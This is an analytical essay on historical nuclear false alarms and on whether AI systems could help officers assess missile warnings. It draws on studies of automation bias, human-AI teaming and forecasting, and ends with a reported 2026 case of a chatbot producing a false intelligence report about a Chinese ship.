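On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. The alarm on 3 June lasted longer. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, SAC's display showed two missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Ten minutes later the Pentagon's display also showed 200 missiles, and soon after that it showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed. NORAD's own screens never showed an attack, because their data came by a different route.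 SAC ended its alert after 33 minutes.

For their Senate report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) interviewed Air Force personnel, whose accounts indicated that every command post had recognized the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and each post was seeing something different. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD talking paper, also lists the numbers' sudden jumps to figures such as 200, 2,000 and 2,020.

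The two senators were less reassured by what happened after the officers recognized the error. They found "an air of confusion" and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began during the confusion. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

The June alarms also provided something close to a trial of an automatic check. After 3 June, NORAD installed a software change to recognize the fault if it came back. The fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the cause. The new software did not identify it immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. NORAD's officers then said they had no confidence in the displays. The programmers had known exactly which error to look for, though they had only three days to prepare. Engineers later added standard error-detecting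 codes, which let the receiving computer check whether a message has changed on the way. This kind of check involves no AI and should stop garbled messages before anyone has to judge them.

An AI system at SAC would have needed access to the sensors or to the other posts' displays to do as well as the officers. With only NORAD's messages, it might still have flagged the jump from two missiles to 200 within seconds as odd. NORAD's remedies included a display of its outgoing messages, which its staff had previously been unable to see. SAC told its duty officer that, in most circumstances, he should compare NORAD's reports with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again, so the explanation remained slightly uncertain.

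Two lesser alarms from the same months depended less on judgement. In October 1979 a coastal radar misidentified a used rocket stage, about to fall out of orbit, as a submarine-launched missile. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired several missiles from near the Kuril Islands as training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that one missile could have landed in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended five minutes later, when it was clear that the missiles would come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. Better tracking software could shorten alarms like these, but it could not determine where a missile was going until the missile had flown far enough.

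### Petrov and the five missiles, 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet warning centre when the satellite system reported five American missiles. A siren sounded and a large red screen flashed "launch", according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019). The system gave its report the "highest" confidence. Petrov later said he had a funny feeling in his gut and put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

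Accounts of what Petrov did differ. Orlando writes that he did nothing, although standard procedure required him to pass the warning on, and that his superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had passed it on. The last claim is doubtful, because under the procedure Podvig describes, Soviet leaders could have waited for confirmation before ordering a launch. Petrov judged the warning correctly, but a mistake by him would not necessarily have started a war.

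Bläsius and Siekmann argue that an AI system would probably have assessed the attack as real and launched a counterattack. It could have launched one only if someone had given it that authority, whatever its assessment. They are right about the assessment if the system had only the satellite signals and confirmation that the satellite had passed its checks, as the actual software did when it reported a strike.

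But Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm was that nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles, and a program can use that reason too. Suppose it starts from even odds of a real attack after the satellite's alarm, as the illustrative machine did after one alarm in a crisis. Suppose also that only one real attack in 1,000 would begin with five missiles or fewer, while nine false alarms in ten would show that few. Such a small number is then 900 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack, and the probability of a real attack falls from 50% to about 0.1%.

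That result depends almost entirely on the figure of one in 1,000. If one attack in ten would begin with so few missiles, the probability falls only to 10%. One reason to choose the higher figure is that an enemy might open with a few missiles aimed at the leadership, or with a single explosion high in the atmosphere to blind the radars. Another is that five missiles could be the first of hundreds.

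Soviet designers might still have included the rule, since their superiors expected a massive strike and the warning system already graded alarms by size. But the people who ordered such a program would have wanted protection against a surprise attack, and the Soviet leadership feared a strike on itself enough to build Perimetr. I can easily imagine a committee accepting Petrov's reasoning in principle and then setting the number high enough to be safe, which would have left the rule with little effect.

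Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, yet he reported a malfunction. By the threshold formula, that choice makes sense only for someone who considers a false report of attack worse than a missed one. Bläsius and Siekmann suggest that he did, writing that he hoped for a false alarm and did not want to be responsible for millions of deaths. A machine with the same estimate and a threshold of 90% would also have reported a malfunction. But Petrov's hope would have inclined him to dismiss a real attack too, so his success on one night is weak evidence of how well he could tell a real attack from a false alarm.

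Testing a modern AI system on the Petrov case would not settle whether a machine would have done better. A general-purpose model's training data includes many accounts of the incident, so the model could reproduce the right answer from them.

### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway's Andøya range to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews detected it, and by most accounts it climbed like an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch weeks in advance, but the crews had not been told. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who reportedly had his nuclear briefcase activated. The alarm ended when further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

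The radar had detected a real rocket, so a program with the same data would probably also have reported a possible missile. Checking a launch against a list of announced launches is clerical work, which software does more dependably than a chain of offices. A program with the Norwegian notice in its database could have offered the right explanation at once. But someone would still have had to enter the notice, and people had failed to pass it on.

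### When air-defence crews were wrong

Air-defence crews also judge approaching objects within minutes, and some of their mistakes have killed people. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. The ship's combat system showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. The US Navy's investigation found that the system's data was accurate and that the crew had misread it because of stress and the expectation of an attack. A simple program that checked the altitude readings would have shown that the aircraft was climbing.

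In Iraq in 2003, by contrast, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues report that the operators had the final decision in both cases but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". The operators failed to prevent a mistake that a fully automatic battery would also have made.

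Bläsius and Siekmann use a third case to argue in the machine's favour. In January 2020, an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran after mistaking it for a cruise missile. The crew expected an American attack because the United States had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani days earlier and Iran had fired missiles at American positions in Iraq only hours before. They argue that a computer would have interpreted the size of the radar signal better and could have checked civil flight plans in the time available.

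Iran's official investigation reported that the crew had failed to realign the battery's radar after moving it, so the airliner seemed to be approaching from the wrong direction. Although checking flight plans is useful, a program that received those bearings might have found no scheduled flight to match them. To do better than the crew, it would have needed data from another radar or a way to check the radar's alignment.

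Expectations misled the crews in 1988 and 2020 but helped the officers in 1960 and 1983. NORAD's officers did not expect an attack while Khrushchev was in New York, and Petrov expected a real attack to be much larger than the one reported. Relying on context helps when the context suggests the right answer. Attacks happen in war zones, so air-defence crews there also have good reason to expect them, and scepticism is riskier for them than for an officer watching for a nuclear strike that has never come.

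### The KGB's computer model

The KGB, the Soviet Union's security service, tried to express the context itself as a number with its VRYAN program. The main source on the program is a February 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House on intelligence. The National Security Archive obtained the review in 2015 after a 12-year effort, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

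According to the review, the model compared the overall power of the two countries using some 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors. It set the United States at 100. Soviet experts considered a score of 60 to 70 safe for their own country and 40 dangerously low, reasoning that a much stronger America would be tempted to strike first. KGB officers abroad meanwhile looked for signs of preparation for war, such as late-night activity in government offices. The Politburo received the model's results monthly, and by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

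The score measured relative strength, and the designers assumed that weakness meant danger of attack. They could not test the weights or the danger threshold because there had been no American first strike to learn from. A weak Soviet economy could lower the score even if nobody in Washington was planning an attack. The selective inputs that Schwartz and Horowitz report made this worse, and the monthly figure made officials' fears look like the result of a calculation. It is hard to establish how far the score influenced any particular decision, since the account comes from American intelligence and the program is not public.

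The KGB's model did not assess attack reports, but it produced something like the prior probability needed to assess them. If the satellite software had used that prior in September 1983, it would have calculated a higher probability that the five missiles it reported were real, and Petrov would have had to reject the output of both systems.

The review concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" in 1983. Part of its evidence came from that November, during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that practised the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet aircraft in East Germany had stopped flying. Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* quotes Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer, who wrote that this "could always be explained". A week into the stand-down, photographs showed fully armed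 fighters on alert at a base there. Perroots had advised against raising the American alert level in response. Software that scored such signs might have detected the Soviet alert sooner. But if American forces had then gone on alert, Soviet officers could have taken it as further proof that an attack was coming, so a more accurate assessment might have made the situation more dangerous.

### An incomplete record

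People have judged every known nuclear alarm correctly in the end, or at least well enough to avoid a launch. None of these alarms involved an actual attack, so the record doesn't show whether people would recognize a real one.

The sample is also small. If people had a 45% chance of failing at each serious alarm, they would still get through five in a row about one time in 20. The sample is biased too. If an alarm had led to a large nuclear war, there might be no historians left to study it, so any historians who study the subject will find only successes, whether the danger was small or large. Investigators can study the shoot-down of an airliner afterwards, which is one reason the air-defence record looks so much worse.

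The set of well-known false alarms is also biased against machines, because an alarm becomes famous when equipment fails and a person notices. When software correctly discards a reflection or corrects an operator's mistake, the event draws little attention.

An unknown number of other false alarms remain secret. The public did not learn of the alarm of 28 May 1980 until decades later, and false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis stayed virtually unknown for many years. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in 1979 that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Marsh reported that NORAD had had no false alarms since 1980, but GAO, the audit office of Congress, testified in 1985 that false events had not stopped. Marsh and GAO may have counted different things. Outsiders know little about Soviet and Russian false alarms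 beyond the cases of 1983 and 1995, and they know of no Chinese cases.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarizes, doubts that the Americans would have handled the false alarms as well in worse conditions. If Soviet missile tests had coincided with one of the alarms, or if relations with Moscow had been more tense, officers might have launched the bombers or gone further. He also thinks that officials learned too little because they blamed a 46-cent chip or a person with the wrong tape instead of how they had designed the command system.

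## Can people judge, or check a machine, in a few minutes?

Each past alarm happened once, to one set of officers, so we can't learn from them how often people would judge an alarm correctly. In an experiment, researchers can give many people the same alarm and count their choices. The best-known experiment on nuclear warning is the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation named after the card that carries the president's launch codes. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at a peace research institute in Hamburg, created it. Other researchers have tested how people respond to a machine's advice in simpler tasks, such as telling friend from enemy.

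### Playing the president

Participants in the Nuclear Biscuit put on a headset and play the American president. Borger (2021) described taking part in *'15 minutes to save the world'*, written for the Guardian. A siren went off while he was watching the news in the Oval Office, and an officer took him down to an underground room. A voice told him that warning sensors had detected the launch of 299 Russian missiles. The military had high confidence that they were heading for the United States, most likely for the missile silos in the north-west, and expected about two million Americans to die. A general pointed to a clock with 12 minutes and 44 seconds left and said that the country would lose all its land-based missiles if the president did not decide in time. An aide then gave him three options for a nuclear strike. The least severe would kill 5 to 15 million Russians and the most severe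 30 to 45 million.

Kütt told Borger that the great majority of participants picked one of the three options and very few chose not to respond. Riles's notes to a later interview with Weiner, *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, put the share who launched at two-thirds, even when participants had heard that the alarm might be false. These accounts don't fit together well, since the second implies that a third held back, but they may refer to different groups. *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (Weiner 2024) mentions one experiment and two controlled observations, and Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security reports that the participants were Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. Weiner and Kütt do not seem to have published launch rates for each group in a journal, although they deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in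 a data archive (Weiner and Kütt 2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*). Most participants evidently launched, but the exact share is uncertain.

Participants noticed the uncertainty, but it seldom stopped them from deciding. Weiner told Borger that people wished they knew more or thought something was unclear, "but there was pressure to make a decision anyway". She thought some picked an option just to get it over with. Borger asked whether a cyberattack could have caused the alarm. His aides said nobody could know for sure, and his national security adviser recalled a recent report that the warning network had repelled one. Borger then rejected all three options and ordered a strike only after the first missiles had landed and someone had confirmed the attack.

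A decision to launch does not show how likely a participant thought the attack was. Some participants may have doubted the report but launched anyway because they thought a missed attack was much worse than a false alarm. Others may have accepted the words "high confidence" without thinking about them. To tell the two groups apart, the researchers would have to ask each participant to estimate the probability of an attack before offering any options.

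The scenario also pushes people towards launching. All three options on the desk were strikes, and an aide asked Borger how he would face the country if he didn't respond. Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, supported the project, and the project's designers wanted members of Congress to see the consequences of existing policy. A real president might face the same pressures, but a calmer script could lead fewer people to launch.

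Borger's account also shows how little of the available time a person may spend thinking. He took a few minutes to remember that he could order someone to turn off the siren, and by then he could not be sure he had heard everything. In the last few minutes he froze. A faster machine assessment would have given him more time, but he was already failing to use some of the time he had.

### The choices on the page

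Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a later survey experiment in which Weiner separately tested one feature of the scenario, the list of options. More people chose not to launch when the list included that option. Without it, some of them picked the strike with the fewest deaths, apparently because it did not occur to them that they could still refuse.

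Adding options can also make some people more willing to accept a nuclear strike. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), by the psychologist Paul Slovic and four co-authors, reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans about using nuclear weapons to save American troops. According to Scientific American, some people who refused a strike when they had only two choices accepted one when the list also included a much deadlier strike, because the smaller one now looked moderate. Even people opposed to nuclear weapons became more willing to use them as the expected number of American deaths rose.

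The people in these surveys chose whether to strike and did not have to judge a warning. But warning officers also report in categories that someone else has chosen. A screen that offers only "attack" and "false alarm" might lead an officer to pick one when nobody can tell yet. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, which Slovic wrote with two other co-authors, recommends putting "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options. A warning display could include a similar choice, but we don't know whether it would help officers as much as it helped survey respondents.

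### Trusting a machine too much or too little

People who receive a machine's advice may show automation bias, the tendency to accept its output without enough checking, or algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject its output even when it deserves trust. An officer with automation bias might pass on a false alarm, or overlook an attack because the machine did not report one, while an officer with algorithm aversion might dismiss a correct warning. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites earlier research suggesting that people grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. If so, automation bias might be a smaller problem in nuclear warning than critics fear.

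Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system. The researchers described the adviser as either highly competent or less competent. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser also affected the results.

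Given this curve, a short training course might move an officer from mild distrust to too much trust. However, the researchers did not assign knowledge of AI at random, so people who knew a lot about it may also have differed in other ways. The effect of the description is easier to interpret because the description was part of the experiment. That effect suggests that a supplier's figures, such as Northrop's 80% cut in false tracks, could change how officers treat a doubtful case before they have used the product.

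*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and colleagues, 2024) describes a study with higher simulated stakes. Participants controlled an imaginary armed drone. They briefly saw eight pictures of targets, each marked as friend or enemy, and then saw one again without its mark. They had to remember whether it showed a friend or an enemy and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave advice, and they could change their answer. UC Merced, where Holbrook works, reports that participants knew the machine had limited abilities and could be wrong. They did not know that its advice was random.

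The two experiments had 135 and 423 participants, according to the Houston Herald. When the robot disagreed, people usually reversed their answer. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time and their final answers only about 50%, no better than chance. The participants seem to have taken the task seriously. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilians and of the damage from a drone strike, and had urged them not to kill innocent people by mistake.

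The result shows that warning people about a machine's limits may do little to stop them trusting it, but not that following the machine is usually a mistake. The robot's advice was random and could not improve anyone's answers, so the experiment could not have found a benefit from following it. A participant who believed that the robot was right 80% of the time and knew that his own memory was right 70% of the time would have been sensible to defer to it. Participants also could not check the robot, because the marked picture was gone and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been correct. Some officers would be in a similar position if a machine combined hundreds of signals that they could not see.

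Holbrook and colleagues varied the robot's body and appearance, which made little difference. They did not vary the time people had to decide, so their results cannot show how much a shorter deadline would worsen the problem.

In a newer study, *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked people to tell photographs of real faces from synthetic ones, with guidance that supposedly came from either humans or AI. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* reports that people with a positive view of AI may be at greater risk of being misled by it. This matters for choosing crews because enthusiasts are the most likely to volunteer to work with new software. But judging faces doesn't have to be done within a missile's flight time, and the researchers did not assign people's attitudes or knowledge.

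### Are two judges better than one?

A government could accept some automation bias if a person and a machine together made fewer mistakes than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, looked for such an advantage in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments compared people alone, AI alone and the two together, and gave 370 results.

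On average, people and machines working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). A standard deviation measures how widely results are spread. The difference is small, but most people would expect the combination to do better. The losses occurred in tasks where people had to make decisions, as they do in attack assessment. The combination did better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

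The outcome also depended on who was better at the task. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Almaatouq is an assistant professor, combinations succeed when people outperform the AI on their own. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the same researchers tested how well each could spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, AI 73% and the combination 69%. This is probably because people who know a subject well can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who know less overrule it when it is right.

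In early warning, then, a human check may help less as the software improves. Officers who are better than the software at recognizing strange reflections can correct many of its errors, but if the software becomes better than they are, their corrections may make the results worse on average. AI systems have improved greatly since the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, so the software is probably the better judge more often now.

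But a warning centre could not use "the better of the two" as a benchmark, because its commander would need to know how often the software and the officers each make mistakes in a real attack, and nobody can measure that. The experiments also found that people with AI usually did better than people without it, so a commander who doesn't know which to trust more might reasonably keep both. Averages also hide rare failures, and a government might accept slightly worse results on ordinary events in return for a person who could catch one catastrophic error. However, Holbrook's participants mostly gave up correct answers when the robot disagreed, so the person might miss it.

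### The dilemma of checking

Suppose an officer needs h seconds to assess an alarm alone, while a machine needs m seconds and the officer needs c seconds to check its answer. Using the machine saves

h − (m + c) seconds.

The machine may take almost no time itself, so the time it saves depends almost entirely on c, the time a person takes to check its answer. A War on the Rocks article describes a hypothetical warning officer who has less than two minutes to evaluate and report. If a proper check takes 110 seconds, the machine saves at most ten. A ten-second check would save up to 110 seconds, but the officer would be approving the machine's answer after only ten seconds of thought.

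An officer's quick approval of a machine's alarm may be only weak evidence of a real attack. In the earlier example of an alarm during a crisis, the chance of a real attack after the alarm was about 50%. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an officer then checks the machine's alarms and approves 99% of the correct ones. How much an approval should raise that 50% chance depends on how many false alarms the officer also approves.

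| Share of false alarms that the officer approves | Likelihood ratio of the approval | Chance of a real attack after approval |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.04 | 51% |
| 50% | 2 | 66% |
| 10% | 9.9 | 91% |

In the first row, the officer has added almost nothing. A commander who hears that "the machine and the officer agree" may still feel much more confident, because it sounds like confirmation from a second source. The officer's presence could then make a false alarm more convincing without making it less likely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes this general problem as the downside of keeping a human in the loop, where over-reliance on the system weakens the user's real control over it.

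The dilemma is less severe when someone can check an answer much faster than they could have found it. A machine might match a rocket to a launch that Norway announced last week and display the notice beside the position of the launch site. An officer could confirm the match in seconds, though finding the notice might have taken half an hour. An enemy could still fire during an announced test, so a match would not rule out an attack.

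An officer has no such quick way to check a verdict of "real attack". The officer would have to rule out sunlight, faulty chips, test data, an intruder in the network and anything else that could produce the same signals. The dilemma is therefore mildest for software that looks for harmless explanations and most serious for software that declares an attack.

Whether an officer has time to check also depends on where the missile came from. With an intercontinental missile, people have to wait several minutes for radar anyway, so an officer can check the satellite data during the wait. With a missile from a nearby submarine, the president has between zero and three minutes to decide under Marsh's timetable, and any checking shortens that time. This is why proposals to speed up assessment appeal most in such cases, even though an officer is then least likely to catch a mistake.

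### Confidence scores and reasons

Designers hope people can check a machine's verdict faster if it comes with supporting information. The Defense Innovation Unit wants its alerts to include a confidence score, the reasoning behind it and the origin of the data. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together.

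A score is useful only if it is well calibrated. In the earlier example of unusual sunlight, the program still reported 82% when the right figure was 53%. An officer who trusted high scores and questioned low ones would have accepted the errors that most needed checking. A fluent explanation could also lead the officer to believe a wrong verdict.

Showing the origin of the data is probably more useful, because the officer then knows where to look. In June 1980, SAC's officers rejected the missile counts on their screens partly by looking at the sensor data directly. A display showing that two alerts come from one satellite would also stop the officer from counting them as two pieces of evidence. But knowing the origin helps only if the officer can reach the original data, has time to look at it and can understand it.

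### Training crews to doubt the machine

Kahn and colleagues recommend training, better design and better procedures to reduce automation bias. They draw on three sets of cases: crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance, accidents in Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and air-defence incidents in the US Army and Navy. The cases show that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users into obvious errors, but not how much a given remedy would reduce it, because they don't compare the same situation with and without the remedy.

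Holbrook's participants had been warned that the machine could fail, which is the simplest form of training. Practice in catching failures seems more promising. Instructors could run drills in which the machine sometimes reports an attack that the satellite and radar data contradict, so that officers learn what its mistakes look like and get used to overruling it. Without such drills, they might never see a serious mistake. If a machine reported a false attack once in a thousand years, almost every officer would serve an entire career without seeing it happen, and so would have reason to trust the machine.

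Drills carry risks too. Any realistic exercise on operational computers could repeat the 1979 false alarm. Officers who see many staged false alarms might also become slow to believe a real one, as Harold Brown worried in 1980. People also need to keep practising the assessment itself, because an officer who has spent years only approving a machine's verdicts may no longer be able to reach one. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns about users who delegate too much of their thinking to machines.

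### Asking the officer first

Another reply is to make the officer judge the alarm before seeing the machine's answer. Holbrook's experiments incidentally tested this, because participants always answered first. Answering first did not protect them from the robot's influence, because they could still change their answers after hearing the robot's, and did.

However, the participants' first answers were useful. If people are right 70% of the time, whichever answer they give, their answer has a likelihood ratio of 70% divided by 30%, or about 2.3. An answer that is right half the time has a ratio of 1 and contains no information. The participants lost the information in their first answers by revising them. A warning centre could avoid that loss by recording the officer's first judgement and sending it to the commander unchanged, next to the machine's.

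This arrangement loses most of the promised speed because the officer still needs the full time for an unaided assessment. The machine can work at the same time, so it adds no delay. In return, the commander gets two assessments that have not influenced each other, though they may share errors because both rely on the same sensors.

The commander also needs a rule for when the human and machine assessments disagree. Requiring both to report an attack before the commander states high confidence will mean fewer false alarms but more missed attacks, and accepting either one will do the opposite. Without a set rule, the problem of weighing a machine's advice in a hurry returns, this time for the commander.

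### Students, crews and presidents

Students and survey participants differ from warning crews, so the experiments could understate or overstate how well crews would perform. Crews know their equipment. If Hayes's figures are right, they see several real missiles even on a quiet shift and soon learn whether their first impressions were correct, whereas Holbrook's participants got no feedback. Crews also confer with other sites before a report goes to senior leaders, while most of these experiments tested people one at a time. But long experience with a machine that is nearly always right can strengthen trust in it. The Patriot crews of 2003 were trained soldiers, yet they accepted their system's errors. Conferring also helps less if everyone on the call is looking at the same program's output.

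A president is in some respects closer to the students. Borger reports that Weiner and Kütt found no evidence that any American president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in realistic drills for this decision; others held table-top discussions or sent a substitute. But politicians may respond differently from the public, as Members of Parliament did in Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys on automated threats. The policy professionals in the Nuclear Biscuit are a useful middle group, and separate results for them would be more informative than the overall launch rate.

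Participants in laboratory studies do not believe that millions of people are about to die. Research on algorithm aversion suggests that real stakes might make people more careful with a machine's advice. But Weiner, speaking about thinking in general, told Borger that people take more mental shortcuts when the stakes are high. Both could be true of the same person, who might distrust the machine but lack the time or attention to work out where it was wrong.

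There is still little research on these questions. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a review of psychological studies since the Cold War, found renewed interest but not yet a coherent research community. Some newer work combines the two lines of research. The European Leadership Network (2026), a security policy group, ran a workshop whose participants included military advisers. They used a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis in which information was uncertain and some of it came through AI. Such a workshop can suggest what to test, but it has too few participants and too little control to measure how often people would make mistakes.

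Armed forces could run much better experiments on their own crews. In a simulator isolated from the live network, they could randomly choose which crews receive a machine's advice, include errors in some of it, vary the time limit, and record each officer's judgement before and after the advice. A few hundred runs would show how often trained officers catch a planted error in two minutes and in five. This method would hardly work for presidents, because there is only one at a time and almost none have been willing to practise.

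## Would AI that reads political context do better?

NORAD's officers in 1960 and Petrov in 1983 judged their alarms partly by things no sensor had measured, such as where the Soviet leader was that day or how an American attack would probably begin. A classifier trained only on missile plumes and radar tracks cannot use such information, but a language model might, because it learns from enormous amounts of text and can read diplomatic cables and newspapers.

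The model could estimate how likely an attack was from intelligence reports, intercepted messages, diplomatic traffic and news, without needing the satellite data. A commander or another program would then combine that prior probability with the likelihood ratio from the sensors. The model could revise its estimate every hour, so a figure would be ready when an alarm came.

Forecasts usually cover a period, whereas the prior in Bayes' theorem concerns a single alarm, so someone would have to convert the forecast into a prior. Suppose the model puts the chance of an attack at 0.01% a year and officers face 100 ambiguous events a year. If an attack came, it would be one of those events, so each event has about a one-in-a-million chance of being the attack. In a tense fortnight with four such events and a 0.4% chance of attack, the prior is one in a thousand. With the illustrative sensor used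 earlier, the higher prior raises the chance that a single alarm is true from 0.1% to 50%. The model would therefore have to be reliable on very small probabilities.

Some useful context isn't political. Chatham House notes that Petrov also knew the satellite system was new and relatively untested. A language model could look for a harmless explanation of a warning without forecasting anything, by carefully reading maintenance logs, exercise schedules and launch notices in many languages, including notices like Norway's in 1995.

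Intelligence agencies already use software for parts of this work. Fortune (2024) reported that the CIA had been using AI for translation and for alerting analysts outside working hours to possibly important events. Anshu Roy, the head of Rhombus Power, said its system drew on more than 5,000 data streams in 250 languages. He expected that being able to predict adversaries' actions would transform national security, though his company sells this capability.

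### Forecasting ordinary events

Language models have become good at forecasting ordinary events. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which puts the same questions to AI systems and people, reported a score of about 0.10 for the best model and 0.08 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. If models kept improving at the same rate, they would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. A system from the start-up Mantic also finished eighth in a summer 2025 contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, ahead of most human entrants.

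A language model can answer hundreds of questions about elections, troop movements and missile tests, and its owners can see how often it was right. This is an advantage over the KGB's VRYAN program, whose weights nobody could test. Few human analysts have a comparable forecasting record. Neither language models nor analysts have a record of predicting nuclear attacks, but NORAD reportedly relied on its analysts' judgement anyway.

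A good Brier score is almost no evidence of skill with tiny probabilities. Suppose the true chance of an attack is one in a million and a model puts it at one in a thousand. On average, this error adds (0.001 − 0.000001)², or about one millionth, to the model's score on that question. The gap between the best model and the superforecasters in 2025 was about 0.02, which is 20,000 times as large. Yet the same thousandfold error would make an alarm with a 0.1% chance of being true appear to have a chance of about 50%.

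Some other scoring rules punish such errors more heavily, but testers would still need cases to score. To show with 95% confidence that a type of event occurs less than once in a thousand cases, testers would need about 3,000 questions where the event didn't happen, by the rule of three, and about three million to show that it occurs less than once in a million. They could collect that many questions about unlikely events in general, but none of the events would be a nuclear attack.

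Forecasters also have better information about ordinary questions than they would about a surprise attack. Pollsters publish surveys before an election, and usually nobody is trying to mislead the forecaster. Only a few people would know about a planned surprise attack, and they would try hard to hide it. A model that reads the news well could still help detect a developing crisis, which leaves many traces. But knowing that relations are very bad is not nearly enough to put the prior probability that an alarm is real at, say, one in a thousand.

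### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

A model needs correct facts before it can estimate anything. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) described a case for CNN in which a chatbot reportedly got them wrong. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces prepared to intercept it. The account relies on unnamed sources, including four for the main events.

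The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. According to The Indian Express, the analyst gave the chatbot a mixture of open sources and classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals). The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to trusting documents in this format.

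According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, all four sources said the military moved towards intercepting the ship, and two said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called the operation off. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts" who checked the underlying information. It is unclear what prompted them to look again.

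Much else is uncertain. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was going. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was commercial or governmental, although the difference may be small. In Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel*, a former senior official calls the internal tools "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked inspectors general to investigate, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* says the material the senators released does not independently establish the failures.

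If the account is right, the operation was stopped because someone could look at the original data and had time to do so. A ship takes days to cross a sea, while an intercontinental missile takes half an hour. The standard format had also removed signs that might have made a reader suspicious earlier. The format of the garbled filler messages of June 1980 had likewise made them look like attack reports.

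Political context may have made the mistake more believable. The United States was at war partly to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, so officials had reason to expect a shipment like this one. They would probably have asked more questions about an equally wrong report of a ship full of nuclear parts heading for Portugal.

One error is not enough to estimate an error rate, and nobody has published how many reports of this kind were correct. A source told CNN that similar false outputs had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Readers may also be getting worse at catching such errors. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on them even when they know the results are wrong. It also quotes a concern that experienced analysts may stop using the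 "gut feeling" they need to identify rare exceptions, and Petrov described his own doubts in almost the same words.

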